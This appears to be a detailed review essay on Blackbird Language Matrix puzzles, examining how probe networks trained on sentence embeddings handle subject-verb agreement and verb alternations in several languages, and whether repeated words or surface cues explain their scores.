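There is some support for treating embeddings as a sum of structure and words, although real embeddings are not neatly divided into the two. In *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify parts of speech from token vectors. For one model, a linear probe, which only weights and adds the numbers in a vector, reached an accuracy of 0.89, and a more flexible probe reached 0.94. A weighted sum can therefore recover most of this grammatical information. *SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (2022) trains sentence embeddings to have separate sections for features such as negation and semantic roles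 (who did what to whom), plus a remainder for everything else. This shows that such a division is possible, but not that ordinary embeddings have one.

Tehenan and colleagues broke token vectors down into components and found that nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the averaged embedding. Type III varies these words, so the part of the embedding that depends on word choice could well be large. However, the models in that study had been tuned to judge similarity of meaning, unlike the Electra model that Merlo and colleagues used.

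Cosine similarity can miss small changes that matter. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about grants, which says that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. BLM candidates are shorter, but many also differ by only one or two words, and the decisive difference may be *is* versus *are*.

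A low cosine is also a poor guide to what two embeddings have in common. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared the averaged embedding of a sentence with the vector of a special token that models such as Electra add to represent the whole sentence. In Electra, the cosine between the two was near zero. Yet a system trained to find phrase structure in one kind of vector did about as well when tested on the other. Nastase and Merlo conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions, which a plain cosine does not detect.

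The system in that experiment compresses each embedding from 768 numbers to five. It must then choose which of eight sentences has the same sequence of singular and plural phrases as the input. The wrong options are random sentences with other patterns, so shared content words help little. Merlo and colleagues ran this test on averaged Electra embeddings and report F1 scores from 0.90 for Romanian to 0.96 for English. In the model above, this means that the right training can make the word noise small. With embeddings from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, however, Nastase and Merlo's system failed to find the phrase structure.

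### Articles, auxiliaries and endings

Even maximal variation leaves some surface word cues in place. French is the clearest case. In the French computer puzzle, keep only *les* (the plural "the"), *est* (is) and *sont* (are):

| | Words kept |
|---|---|
| Sentence 5 | est |
| Sentence 6 | les, sont |
| Sentence 7 | les, est |
| 6 + 7 − 5 | les, les, sont |

The correct answer contains *les* twice and *sont* once, and would still do so if every noun were replaced by one that takes the same kind of article. In An and colleagues' printed example, four of the five wrong answers have different counts. The fifth has the same counts but a plural second attractor, which is marked by another function word, *des* (of the).

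The cues in actual type III puzzles are less regular. In one French seed, *Le propriétaire des perroquets viendra* (the owner of the parrots will come), *des* marks the plural attractor, but the verb is neither *est* nor *sont*. Its ending marks number instead, since the plural is *viendront*. English has fewer such cues because *the* never changes, but it still has *is* and *are* and the *-s* on most plural nouns. In the type III example above, sentences 5, 6 and 7 have zero, one and one plural nouns. Adding the counts for 6 and 7 and subtracting the count for 5 correctly gives two for the answer. Romanian puts both number and the article into the noun's ending, as in *posesorul* (the owner) and *posesorii* (the owners). In the spray/load puzzles, *The grain was sown by the monks* and *The suitcase was loaded by the buyer* share no content words, but *was* and *by* show that both are passive.

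A system can count plural markers such as *les* without knowing the agreement rule. *L'ordinateur avec les programmes* and *Les ordinateurs avec le programme* each contain one *les*, so the count alone does not show which noun is the subject.

Some evidence suggests that probes depend on these language-specific markers. In *Exploring syntactic information in sentence embeddings through multilingual subject-verb agreement*, Nastase, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained the phrase-structure system on one language and tested it on others, this time using the special-token vectors from Electra. The system scored 0.98 on French when trained on French, but only 0.16 when trained on English, little better than the 0.125 expected from guessing. It scored 0.37 on French when trained on Italian, which, like French, marks number and the start of phrases with articles. Nastase and colleagues infer that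 the system assembles the structure from shallow clues in each language.

This version of Electra was trained on English text, so it had little chance to learn what English has in common with Romanian. That weakens the wider claim that language models lack shared structure. But it makes the French result more telling, because if a model trained on English can support a score of 0.98 in French, recognisable articles and endings may explain much of that score.

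A model can also represent grammatical number more abstractly. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports that a model represents the subject's number along a single dimension that English and Spanish share. A model may still pick up number from articles and endings, even if it then stores it in a form that no longer depends on them. Varying the nouns and verbs cannot show whether it does, which is one reason later experiments replace noun phrases with pronouns.

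## What did the first experiment on French agreement find?

In the first BLM experiment on agreement, a small network solved 230 of 231 French puzzles when the sentences in each puzzle reused the same few words. When nearly every sentence used different words, the same network solved only 57 per cent. An and colleagues concluded that it had succeeded by relying on superficial clues. Some of their scores support this conclusion, but others do not fit it.

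### Two networks trained on BERT embeddings

An and colleagues used multilingual BERT to turn each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers. Like CamemBERT, this model learned to fill in missing words, and its training text covered about a hundred languages. FlauBERT, which learned from French alone, gave lower scores in preliminary experiments. The researchers trained only the probe, not BERT itself. With six candidate answers, random guessing would score about 0.17.

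They built the probe in two ways. One is a feed-forward network, which joins the seven embeddings into one list of 5,376 numbers. Three layers then reduce this list to 2,688 numbers, transform it, and reduce it again to 768. Every number in a layer depends on every number in the layer before, so the network can combine information from anywhere in the seven sentences. The network has nearly 24 million adjustable weights, which is a lot for a training set of about 2,000 puzzles.

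The convolutional network stacks the embeddings in a grid with one row per sentence and slides a three-by-three window across it, so each window covers only three neighbouring sentences and three neighbouring values in their embeddings. After three such layers, a final layer combines the results. This design should work well if, for example, BERT encodes whether the subject is singular or plural in a few adjacent positions of the embedding.

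An and colleagues trained each network on one type of puzzle at a time, going through the training data 50 times. They then tested it on all three types, which range from minimal (type I) to maximal (type III) lexical variation.

### Scores with all the training data

The feed-forward network produced this train-by-test grid of F1 scores:

| Trained on | Training puzzles | Tested on type I | Tested on type II | Tested on type III |
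|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 2,073 | 0.996 | 0.651 | 0.572 |
| Type II | 34,560 | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.747 |
| Type III | 34,560 | 0.974 | 0.906 | 0.879 |

When trained on type I, the network scored almost perfectly on type I, but its score fell by about a third when one word per sentence was changed. When trained on type III, it did well on every type, even type I, which it had never seen. Its score of 0.879 on type III cannot come from content words that repeat within a puzzle, because type III puzzles have hardly any.

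The convolutional network did about as well when trained and tested on type I (0.989), but worse when trained and tested on type III (0.671), where the words are more varied. An and colleagues suggest that the useful patterns are spread across the embeddings, so a network that processes small neighbourhoods misses some of them.

Each score is an average over five runs, but for the feed-forward network the reported spread between runs is exactly zero in all nine cells, most likely because all five runs started from the same random settings. The type I row gives a better indication of the natural variation, because An and colleagues report that set-up twice. The two sets of scores differ by at most 0.008.

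A more serious problem is that the type II and type III training sets are nearly 17 times as large as the type I set, so the high scores in the lower rows could come from either the more varied words or the additional training data.

### Scores with equal amounts of data

To separate the two, An and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,073 puzzles of each type, of which 1,658 served for training and 415 for checking progress. The feed-forward network now scored:

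| Trained on | Tested on type I | Tested on type II | Tested on type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 0.990 | 0.649 | 0.564 |
| Type II | 0.558 | 0.478 | 0.462 |
| Type III | 0.546 | 0.477 | 0.467 |

With less data, the score for training and testing on the same type fell from 0.958 to 0.478 for type II and from 0.879 to 0.467 for type III. Yet the same number of type I puzzles had been enough to score 0.990 on type I. An and colleagues inferred that type I puzzles are easy to learn because they contain superficial clues, and that these clues do not carry over to puzzles with more varied words.

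### Which wrong answers did the networks choose?

Both networks' most common mistake was to choose the candidate in which the second attractor has the wrong number. In the paper's example, that candidate is *Les ordinateurs avec les programmes des expériences sont en panne* (the computers with the programs of the experiments are out of order), where *expériences* should be singular. The networks seldom chose the candidates with a missing attractor or with *et* (and) in place of *de* (of), which differ more visibly from the right answer.

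The second attractor is the noun closest to the verb, so An and colleagues concluded that the networks were "rather shallow" and gave too much weight to nearness to the verb. They argued that if the networks had learned the structural rule properly, "lexical variation would not prove so disrupting" and nearness would matter less.

Human speakers make agreement errors too, but apparently of a different kind. In the experiments by Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol that supplied the French phrases, errors depended on an attractor's distance from the subject in the structure of the sentence. That would make *programme* more misleading than *expérience* for people, but *expérience* misled the networks more. An and colleagues did not test people on the puzzles, and people might also find type III harder than type I. If so, a drop in score would be weak evidence that a solver hasn't learned the rule.

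It is also hard to call the networks' most common mistake an agreement error. In the sentence about the experiments, the subject and the verb are both plural, so the sentence is grammatical. Nastase and Merlo (2023), in *Grammatical information in BERT sentence embeddings as two-dimensional arrays*, found that errors on the same French data were almost always of this kind, but still interpreted them as "a local kind of agreement", in which the network tends to choose a candidate whose last noun matches the verb. In their later experiments, Merlo and colleagues instead point out that such answers obey the agreement rule and break only the pattern of the sequence.

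The 2023 data could help decide between these explanations. In some puzzles, the second attractor should be plural, but the wrong candidate makes it singular. If the verb is plural, the last noun in the wrong candidate then doesn't match it. A network that matches the verb to the nearest noun should seldom choose this candidate, while a network that has only lost track of the second attractor should choose it about as often as before.

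The answer set also makes it hard to tell how much any score depends on agreement. In the printed example, only one of the six candidates breaks the agreement rule, so a system that detected only agreement errors would have to guess among the other five and would score 0.20. But a system that tracked the nouns and ignored the verb could solve the puzzle completely, because the ungrammatical candidate also has a singular subject where the pattern requires a plural one. Nastase and Merlo (2024), in *Are there identifiable structural parts in the sentence embedding whole?*, built a new answer set to separate mistakes about the sequence from mistakes about agreement.

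### Does the conclusion follow from the scores?

An and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on the drop in type II and type III scores when they reduced the training data. The drop shows that a network needs more examples to learn from varied puzzles, but not how a network trained on type I solves its own puzzles, since that network's training data stayed the same.

The rest of the equal-data grid is harder to reconcile with the conclusion, because training on type I puzzles gave the best scores on both type II and type III. It should have been poor preparation for them if type I puzzles taught only clues that fail when the words vary. On type II, the network trained on type I scored 0.649, against 0.478 for the one trained on type II. On type III, it scored 0.564, against 0.467 for the one trained on type III. Both test sets have 3,840 puzzles, so the advantage is about 650 type II puzzles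 and 370 type III puzzles, far more than luck in choosing the test puzzles would produce. The convolutional network shows the same order, with 0.649 against 0.523 on type II and 0.537 against 0.466 on type III.

A score of 0.564 is more than three times what blind guessing would get, so the network must have learned something that still works when the words change. But a system that ruled out every wrong candidate except the one with the wrong second attractor, and then guessed between the remaining two, would score 0.5. Given which mistakes the networks made, they may have done something close to this.

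A score above chance also doesn't show that the network used structure. In *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) studied French agreement between objects and verbs, as in *les lettres que Marie a écrites* (the letters that Marie wrote), where *écrites* is feminine plural to match *lettres*. They found that simple surface heuristics could achieve high accuracy on this task. Heuristics based on articles and endings could similarly help in type III puzzles, where those cues remain.

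#### A repeat of the experiment with other networks

Nastase and Merlo, two of the original study's five authors, repeated the equal-data experiment in 2023. They trained for 120 passes instead of 50, which matters because a network makes far fewer adjustments in 50 passes through a small dataset than in 50 passes through a large one. They also tried networks that force the information through a bottleneck.

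The most successful of these, a dual variational autoencoder, arranges the 768 numbers of each embedding in a 48 by 16 grid and detects patterns with a large window. It compresses the seven-sentence context into five numbers, from which it must produce both the answer and an approximate copy of the context. It has about 238,000 weights, a fiftieth as many as the feed-forward network in the same study, so it has less capacity to memorise details.

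| Network | Trained on | Tested on type I | Tested on type II | Tested on type III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Type I | 0.987 | 0.648 | 0.564 |
| Feed-forward | Type II | 0.580 | 0.534 | 0.497 |
| Feed-forward | Type III | 0.489 | 0.454 | 0.442 |
| Dual autoencoder | Type I | 0.989 | 0.686 | 0.607 |
| Dual autoencoder | Type II | 0.824 | 0.686 | 0.597 |
| Dual autoencoder | Type III | 0.728 | 0.610 | 0.579 |

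The feed-forward network again did best on every test after training on type I, so stopping too early did not cause the original result. With the dual autoencoder, the advantage of training on type I nearly disappeared on varied puzzles, because training on type II and type III worked much better than before. A simpler autoencoder, which did not have to copy the context, did slightly better on type II and type III after training on type II than after training on type I (0.683 against 0.673, and 0.585 against 0.578). Whether repeated words are better for training therefore depends on the network. But training on type I did not make any network in the study much worse on varied puzzles, as the original conclusion would lead one to expect.

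Nastase and Merlo also varied the training data from 50 to 2,073 puzzles and found that the dual autoencoder learned fastest from type I. They concluded that a suitable network can find "robust patterns" in a small amount of simple data, and that varied words obscure those patterns, so a network needs more examples to find them. This differs considerably from the interpretation An and colleagues had published earlier the same year.

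#### The part that survives

Some dependence on repeated words remains. The best evidence is the difference between type II and type III scores in the full-data grid, since both tests draw on the same stock of sentences. The feed-forward network trained on type II scored 0.958 on type II but 0.747 on type III, so losing the repetition within each puzzle lowered its score by 0.21.

The score of the network trained on type III fell only slightly, from 0.906 to 0.879. Training on puzzles with repeated words thus made the network depend on the repetition, which training on varied puzzles largely prevented.

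For the network trained on type I, the corresponding drop is 0.08, from 0.651 to 0.572. The much larger fall from 0.996 to 0.651 is less informative, because moving from type I to type II also introduces nouns and verbs absent from the network's training data. An and colleagues are right that the near-perfect score on type I greatly overstates how well the network performs on other words, but less repetition within the puzzles can explain only part of the fall.

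A network can also depend on repetition without matching words. Varied words can hide structure that the network would otherwise use, as in the previous section's model, and that alone could lower its score.

### The same sentences in training and test

Because An and colleagues split the puzzles at random, the training puzzles contain many of the test sentences as well as their vocabulary.

By a rough count, 1,152 different sentences can appear in a context or as a right answer. Each of the 32 seeds yields 12 for each of the three clause types, four with one attractor and eight with two. The 1,658 type I puzzles used for training have eight sentences each, counting the right answer, or 13,264 in all. Each sentence therefore appears about 12 times on average in every pass through the training data, and a test puzzle will rarely contain one that is new to the network.

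Word replacement raises the number of different sentences to at most 19,200 (32 seeds × 12 sentence structures × 10 positions across the clause types × 5 fillers for each position). The full type II and type III training sets are also much larger than the type I set, so each sentence still occurs about 12 times. In the smaller training sets, each occurs only about 0.7 times on average, so around half of the sentences in the test puzzles would be new to the network.

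This gives another explanation for the low scores in the equal-data grid. An and colleagues equalised the number of puzzles but not how often each sentence appeared in training. A network trained on 1,658 varied puzzles has to learn the pattern from many sentences that appear only once per pass, while a network trained on type I does not. The difference between 0.990 and 0.467 therefore reflects both the varied words within a puzzle and the less familiar sentences.

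An experimenter could tell these two explanations apart by exchanging type I sentences of the same structure between puzzles. The new puzzles would have varied words, but there would be just as many puzzles, and each sentence would occur as often as before. If the score still fell from 0.99 to around 0.5, variation within the puzzles would be responsible. If it stayed high, most of the fall in the original experiment would have come from unfamiliar sentences.

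Overlap also weakens the evidence from the high scores. The 0.879 on type III shows that the network doesn't need repetition within a puzzle, but not that it can handle new sentences. It could have memorised which singular and plural nouns go with each familiar embedding, then learned the order of these patterns in a puzzle.

The network trained on type I could not rely on memory as much, because most of the type II and type III sentences were new to it. But each of these sentences differs from a training sentence by at most one word. For example, *Les serveurs avec le programme sont en panne* (the servers with the program are out of order) is close enough to the sentence about computers that BERT may well give the two similar embeddings. The score of 0.564 may therefore reflect how well the network handles near-copies of training sentences. Splitting the data by seed, with 28 seeds for training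 and the other four for testing, would prevent this, because no test sentence would then be a near-copy of a training sentence from the same seed.

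## Do verb alternations show the same dependence on repeated words?

Only some verb alternations show this dependence. With verbs like *spray*, as with French agreement, a network trained on puzzles with repeated words has trouble when nearly all the words vary. With verbs like *break* and *paint*, the same change unexpectedly improves performance, and English puzzles about *paint* verbs are easier when the words vary.

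### Same form, different roles

A semantic role is the part that a participant plays in an event. The agent acts, the theme is the thing that moves or changes, and the location is where the theme ends up. Each alternation fits them into a sentence in two ways:

| Alternation | First pattern | Second pattern | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray/load | The student sprays the paint onto the wall. | The student sprays the wall with the paint. | The direct object is first the theme, then the location |
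| Change of state | The artist broke the vase. | The vase broke. | The subject is first the agent, then the theme |
| Object drop | The artist painted the vase. | The artist painted. | The object disappears, and the subject is still the agent |

*The vase broke* and *The artist painted* both consist of an article, a noun and a verb, but the vase undergoes the event and the artist causes it. The form of the sentences doesn't show this difference, so a reader has to know something about breaking and painting, or at least about vases and artists. In agreement, by contrast, word forms show whether a noun is singular or plural. *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification* accordingly describes agreement as the more structural task and alternations as also requiring semantic information.

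### A puzzle about melted butter

Samo and Merlo give this change-of-state puzzle with minimal lexical variation:

| | Sentence | Subject | Verb | Last phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chef melted the butter on the stove. | agent | active | other |
| 2 | The chef melted the butter by mistake. | agent | active | *by* |
| 3 | The butter was melted by the chef on the stove. | theme | passive | other |
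| 4 | The butter was melted by the chef by mistake. | theme | passive | *by* |
| 5 | The butter was melted on the stove. | theme | passive | other |
| 6 | The butter was melted by mistake. | theme | passive | *by* |
| 7 | The butter melted on the stove. | theme | active | other |
| 8 | ??? | ? | ? | ? |

The last phrase alternates between one with *by* and one without, so the eighth sentence must be the seventh with *by mistake* at the end. The candidates are:

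| Candidate | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| The butter melted by mistake. | Nothing |
| The chef melted by mistake. | The subject is the agent |
| The butter was melted by the chef. | The verb is passive, and *by* introduces the agent |
| The chef was melted by the butter. | The same, with the roles swapped |
| The chef melted the butter. | There is an object |
| The butter melted the chef. | The same, with the roles swapped |
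| The butter melted by the chef. | *By* introduces an agent after an active verb |
| The chef melted by the butter. | The same, with the roles swapped |

The object-drop puzzle follows the same pattern as the change-of-state puzzle for its first six sentences. Its seventh has the agent as subject, as in *The artist painted in the studio*, so the right answer does too. The type of sentence that is right in one puzzle is a wrong answer in the other.

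When words are repeated, the arithmetic that solved the agreement puzzle also works here. Adding the counts of each word in sentences 6 and 7 and subtracting those in sentence 5 leaves *the, butter, melted, by, mistake*, and only the right answer has exactly these words. The same calculation solves the object-drop puzzle, so a system could solve both without any notion of agent or theme.

Puzzles about the spray/load alternation are less vulnerable to word counting. *BLM-s/lE* (Samo, Nastase and colleagues, 2023) uses puzzles that open with one of the two patterns, continue with six passive sentences, and require the other pattern as the answer. In one type I puzzle, the first sentence is *The buyer can load the tools in bags*, the fourth is *The tools were loaded in bags*, and the seventh is *Bags were loaded with the tools*. Adding the words of sentences 1 and 7 and subtracting those of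 sentence 4 gives the words of the right answer, *The buyer can load bags with the tools*. But a wrong candidate, *Bags can load the buyer with the tools*, has exactly the same words. A system that only counted words would have to choose between these two at random and would score 0.5. To do better, it must use word order or the fact that buyers, unlike bags, load things.

### Spray/load: the expected weakness, in two sizes

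Spray/load also allows a cleaner comparison between types than French agreement does, because all three types use the same verbs and nouns. Type III therefore introduces no new vocabulary, unlike the more varied French puzzles. Samo and colleagues combined these words into 3,750 puzzles of type I (30 verbs × 5 agents × 5 themes × 5 locations) and made 15,000 of each of the other two types. Each puzzle has nine candidates, so random guessing would score about 0.11.

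They tested a feed-forward and a convolutional network on embeddings from RoBERTa. The feed-forward network did much better, and they then used it on embeddings from Electra. They ran every combination of training and test type twice, once with all the training data and once with type II and type III cut to about the size of type I. Scores were high throughout. The hardest combination was training on type I and testing on type III, but with Electra even this scored above 0.80. Scores differed little between the two patterns the network had to produce.

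Merlo and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a similar feed-forward network. Training on type I and testing on type III was again the hardest pairing, but this time they could report only that the score stayed above 0.40.

| | Samo and colleagues (2023) | Merlo and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | RoBERTa and Electra | Electra and OpenAI-GPT |
| Sentence embedding | Vector of a special token | Average of the token vectors |
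| How the network scores a match | Cosine | Dot product |
| Type I puzzles for training and development | Up to 3,375 | 2,000 |
| Trained on type I, tested on type III | Above 0.80 with Electra | Above 0.40 |

OpenAI-GPT, an early model from 2018, learned by predicting the next word, whereas Electra learned to detect replaced words. The two studies use the same words in their puzzles but differ in several other ways, so it is hard to know which difference matters most. How poorly a network performs on varied words therefore depends heavily on how the researchers compute the embeddings and train the network.

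Both studies conclude that lexical variation is "not a deterring factor" in finding the patterns, but the two scores don't seem to support that conclusion equally.

 A score of 0.40 is well above guessing, but it may leave as many as three puzzles in five unsolved.

The networks' mistakes also differ between pairings of training and test data. With OpenAI-GPT embeddings, networks trained on type I and tested on type III mostly chose candidates with two nouns and no preposition after the verb (*The buyer can load bags the tools*), two prepositional phrases (*The buyer can load in bags with the tools*) or an unsuitable preposition (*The buyer can load bags under the tools*). Merlo and colleagues call these sentences grammatical and infer that the networks failed on the sequence rather than the grammar. That fits the third example but not the first, which is ungrammatical. Samo and colleagues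 took the first two kinds of error as evidence that a network had learned the order of the roles but not the syntax.

In the other pairings, swapped roles were much more prominent, as in *Bags can load the buyer with the tools*. When the words repeat, a system that matches words should make this mistake, because the candidate has the same words as the right answer. But in 2023, networks trained on type III, where candidates share few words, also made mainly this mistake, so matching words cannot be the only cause.

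### *Break* and *paint*: an unexpected improvement

Merlo and colleagues used 30 change-of-state verbs and 30 object-drop verbs in both English and Italian, with 2,000 training puzzles and 300 test puzzles of each type. The results broadly resembled those for spray/load, except that Italian scores were lower overall, and training on type I and testing on type III produced what they call a "marked and unexpected improvement".

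They offer no explanation, but the puzzles contain two cues that could still help after a complete change of vocabulary. One is that agents are usually people and themes are usually things. A network trained on examples with butter and vases could learn to expect a thing as the subject, then apply this to doors and situations. It would be relying on the meaning of nouns, without having learned which verbs allow the alternation.

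The other cue is the template. In every change-of-state puzzle, the right answer has a theme, an active verb and a *by* phrase. A network trained only on these puzzles could learn to produce the same kind of vector every time and ignore the seven context sentences. An and colleagues made this harder in the French agreement data by varying the order of the sequences. One could measure the problem in the change-of-state data by training a network on the candidates alone and counting how many puzzles it solves.

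These cues could explain why a network trained on type I does well on type III, but not why it would do better on type III than on less varied puzzles.

### MinLex and MaxLex in English

Samo and Merlo compared minimal and maximal lexical variation directly, using 2,700 training puzzles and 300 test puzzles for each level. They found MinLex easier than MaxLex across languages, except for English object-drop verbs. Their error counts for English show how this exception arises:

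| | Change of state, MinLex | Change of state, MaxLex | Object drop, MinLex | Object drop, MaxLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right form, wrong subject role | 21 | 49 | 35 | 12 |
| All other errors | 7 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| Total errors out of 300 | 28 | 53 | 55 | 29 |
| Puzzles solved | 91% | 82% | 82% | 90% |

With varied words, the networks solved 25 fewer change-of-state puzzles and 26 more object-drop puzzles than with repeated words. Their total errors barely changed, from 83 with repeated words to 82 with varied words. If the puzzles were independent, the difference in each class would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But many puzzles share a verb, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

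Nearly all of the change is in the first row. In change-of-state puzzles, the error in that row is an agent as subject (*The chef melted by mistake*), and it became more common when the words varied. In object-drop puzzles, the error is a theme as subject (*The vase painted by mistake*), and it became less common. Varied words therefore moved the networks' choices towards agents in both classes, which lowered the score on change-of-state puzzles and raised it on object-drop puzzles.

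Repeated words may also have the opposite effect. The theme is the subject of five of the seven context sentences in a change-of-state puzzle, and of four in an object-drop puzzle. A network that favoured the most frequent subject would correctly choose *butter* in the first but wrongly choose *vase* in the second. The Italian results count against this as a general explanation, since Italian object-drop puzzles have the same arrangement but were easier in MinLex.

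### Italian, German and Hebrew

Italian marks the difference between the two classes with the small word *si*, which appears in *Il vaso si ruppe* (the vase broke) but not in *L'artista dipingeva* (the artist painted). Italian puzzles therefore have two extra candidates, in which *si* is missing or out of place. This cue may be why repeated subjects misled the network less in Italian, where object-drop errors rose from 26 in MinLex to 57 in MaxLex.

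The Italian change-of-state counts are less reliable. One row in the appendix repeats the English figures of 21 and 49. Another lists 26 and 76 errors with a missing *si*, although the text says this error was not prominent. Electra was trained on English text, so lower scores in Italian may reflect poor embeddings more than the properties of Italian verbs.

For German, Samo and Merlo used a different puzzle, which they also made in English and Italian. It deals only with food and the people who prepare it. It has three candidate answers, so guessing would score 0.33. Relative clauses such as *the cheese that melts* show which noun can fill which position. Scores in English were 0.983 when the answer was intransitive (*The cheese melts*) and 0.971 when it was transitive (*The chef melts the cheese*). In Italian, the score reached 0.733 in MaxLex when the answer was intransitive.

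German articles change with a noun's grammatical function, but only masculine articles distinguish subject from object. In *Der Künstler zerbrach den Becher* (the artist broke the cup), *der* marks the subject and *den* the object. When the cup is the subject, it takes *der*, as in *Der Becher zerbrach* (the cup broke). Samo and Merlo made one German set with only masculine nouns and another with all three genders. The network did better on the masculine set, where it scored up to 0.950, and the advantage was clearest when the answer was transitive.

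The articles are most useful in transitive sentences, which have both *der* and *den* and so show which noun is the subject. In the intransitive candidates *Der Käse schmilzt* (the cheese melts) and *Der Chef schmilzt* (the chef melts), both nouns take *der*, so the article doesn't indicate which one should be melting. The German advantage may therefore come from the articles, a surface cue that remains when every noun and verb changes.

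The Hebrew puzzles have no MinLex version, so they can't be used to test whether repeated words help, but the results did depend on the language model. On sentences from news and encyclopaedia articles, embeddings from AlephBERT, a Hebrew model, gave better results than embeddings from Electra, whose errors looked like guesses. When Samo and Merlo reduced each sentence to its verb, the two models did about equally well.

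### Why do networks choose *The artist broke*?

The most common mistake in the change-of-state puzzles is a sentence like *The artist broke* instead of *The vase broke*. Researchers disagree about what kind of mistake this is. Samo and Merlo call it a grammatical error. Merlo and colleagues call it a semantic error when discussing the feed-forward network, but a sequence error when discussing a later system.

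*The chef melted by mistake* has an active verb, no object and a *by* phrase, as the pattern requires, so the failure is not one of form. In English MaxLex, only 4 of the 300 answers had any other fault.

Missing knowledge of the verb explains errors in MaxLex better than errors in MinLex. In the butter puzzle, the seventh sentence shows that butter can melt without an agent, so a solver only has to keep the same subject. A network that chooses the chef has failed to follow the sequence, regardless of what it has learned about *melt*. In MaxLex, the seventh sentence might be *The door opened at midnight*, with *The situation improved* and *My roommate fried last night* among the candidates. Nothing in the context shows what role the subject of *fried* plays, so the solver must already know it. The rise from 21 to 49 such errors fits this difference.

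Language models do seem to encode some knowledge of verb alternations. Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, found that word and sentence embeddings contain information about which alternations a verb allows. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, taught models a new noun in one position and tested it in a related one. The models did well when both positions had appeared in their original training, such as the object of active *spray* and the subject of passive *spray*. But a model could encode that *break* allows an alternation without representing *the vase* as the theme in a particular sentence. Nastase, Samo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Italian sentence embeddings properties through multi-tasking*, doubt that sentence embeddings contain roles in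 such an abstract form.

Merlo and colleagues' test of sentence patterns does not settle this question. Their system recognised the seven patterns in the English change-of-state puzzles with an F1 of 0.909, and those in the object-drop puzzles with 0.951. But within each class, only one pattern has an active verb and no object, so the system never had to tell *The vase broke* from *The artist broke*. It could identify every pattern from the verb form, the prepositions and the number of phrases.

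Merlo and colleagues also point to a preference, shared by people, for treating the first noun as the agent. This fits the errors in MaxLex, where there were 49 wrong agents in change-of-state puzzles and 12 wrong themes in object-drop puzzles, but not those in MinLex, where wrong themes outnumbered wrong agents 35 to 21. If the networks have this preference, repeated words can override it.

### What remains of the repetition explanation?

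Repeated words seem to affect which candidate a network chooses, and they raise the score only if they favour the right one. This is easier to defend than the broader claim that reusing words explains success in general, which predicts that scores will fall whenever the words become more varied. Scores for spray/load do fall, although the size of the fall depends on the set-up. English object-drop verbs contradict the prediction, and so does the improvement from type I to type III for both classes.

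A high MaxLex score also does not establish that a network has learned roles, since the network could succeed by telling people from things or by relying on a pattern that all the correct answers share. Training one network on a mixture of change-of-state and object-drop puzzles would remove the second shortcut, because the correct subject would be a theme in some puzzles and an agent in others. Removing the first would require sentences in which the agent is not a person, such as *The wind broke the vase*, or the theme is a person, such as *The nurse washed the child*.

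## Does a more varied vocabulary in training teach structure?

Networks trained on about 2,000 puzzles usually learn no more about structure from varied words than from repeated ones. In the four-language agreement experiments of Merlo and colleagues, training on type I puzzles, which have minimal lexical variation, often gave the best scores even on type II and type III puzzles. Varied training worked better when networks had many more puzzles to learn from, or when a redesigned system first compressed every sentence to a few numbers.

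### Why variety might help or hinder

Suppose a network has to learn which verb form goes with which subject. If the training puzzles contain a single noun, it can memorise that *computers* goes with *are*. With a thousand nouns, it must either memorise a thousand such pairs or learn that plural subjects take plural verbs. The more words there are, the more memorisation the rule avoids, so a varied vocabulary should make the network more likely to learn the patterns that stay constant across words.

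Rebecca Gómez found a similar effect in human learners. In *Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure* (2002), adults listened to three-word strings from an invented language in which the first word determined the third. Each group heard middle words drawn from a pool of 2, 6, 12 or 24. All groups heard the same number of strings, but only the group with 24 middle words learned which first and third words belonged together. Infants of 18 months also learned these pairings only with the largest pool.

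In that experiment, however, only the material between the related words varied. The related words came from a small fixed set, so a listener could succeed by remembering a few pairs. In a type III agreement puzzle, the subject and the verb also vary. A closer equivalent to the experiment would keep *computer* and *broken* in every sentence and change only the attractors.

Variety may also hinder learning by adding noise. To learn how an embedding encodes number, a network has to compare examples, and differences between their words make the comparison less precise. If these differences add noise with standard deviation s to each example, averaging over n independent examples reduces it to s/√n. If s is four times as large, the same precision requires sixteen times as many examples. Training a network is more complicated than taking an average, but in a small dataset the added noise could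 easily outweigh the benefit of removing shortcuts.

### Agreement in four languages

Merlo and colleagues expected variety to help, with training on type III giving higher scores than training on type I. They tested this in English, French, Italian and Romanian with a feed-forward network much like the one used in 2023. For each language and type, they drew 2,000 puzzles, using 1,600 for training and 400 to check progress. The network went through the 1,600 puzzles 120 times in batches of 100, for a total of 1,920 weight updates. The type I test sets have 256 puzzles each, and the others have between 4,060 and 4,830. Each puzzle has eight candidates, so guessing would score 0.125.

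The network did acceptably in English, French and Italian, but less well in Romanian. Training on type I gave the best results in many pairings of training and test type, especially with Electra embeddings. Varied training sometimes produced a robust network, but Merlo and colleagues write that more often it "overwhelms the system". They associate this problem particularly with languages whose embeddings are based on less text.

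So the advantage of type I training in the 2023 equal-data experiment was not limited to French or to multilingual BERT. But the newer experiment probably has the same weakness as the older one: each sentence appears less often in the varied training sets, and this alone could make them harder to learn from.

Most wrong answers in all four languages had an attractor with the wrong grammatical number. With OpenAI-GPT embeddings, which gave lower scores overall, the network also chose some candidates with the wrong verb form. So the networks were worse at tracking the attractors through the sequence than at matching the verb to its subject.

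### Compressing a sentence to five numbers

If varied words make the pattern harder to find, removing that variation before solving the puzzle should help. Nastase and Merlo developed a two-level system for this. The sentence level compresses each sentence, and the task level solves the puzzle from the compressed versions. Merlo and colleagues then used the system on the agreement, spray/load, change-of-state and object-drop puzzles.

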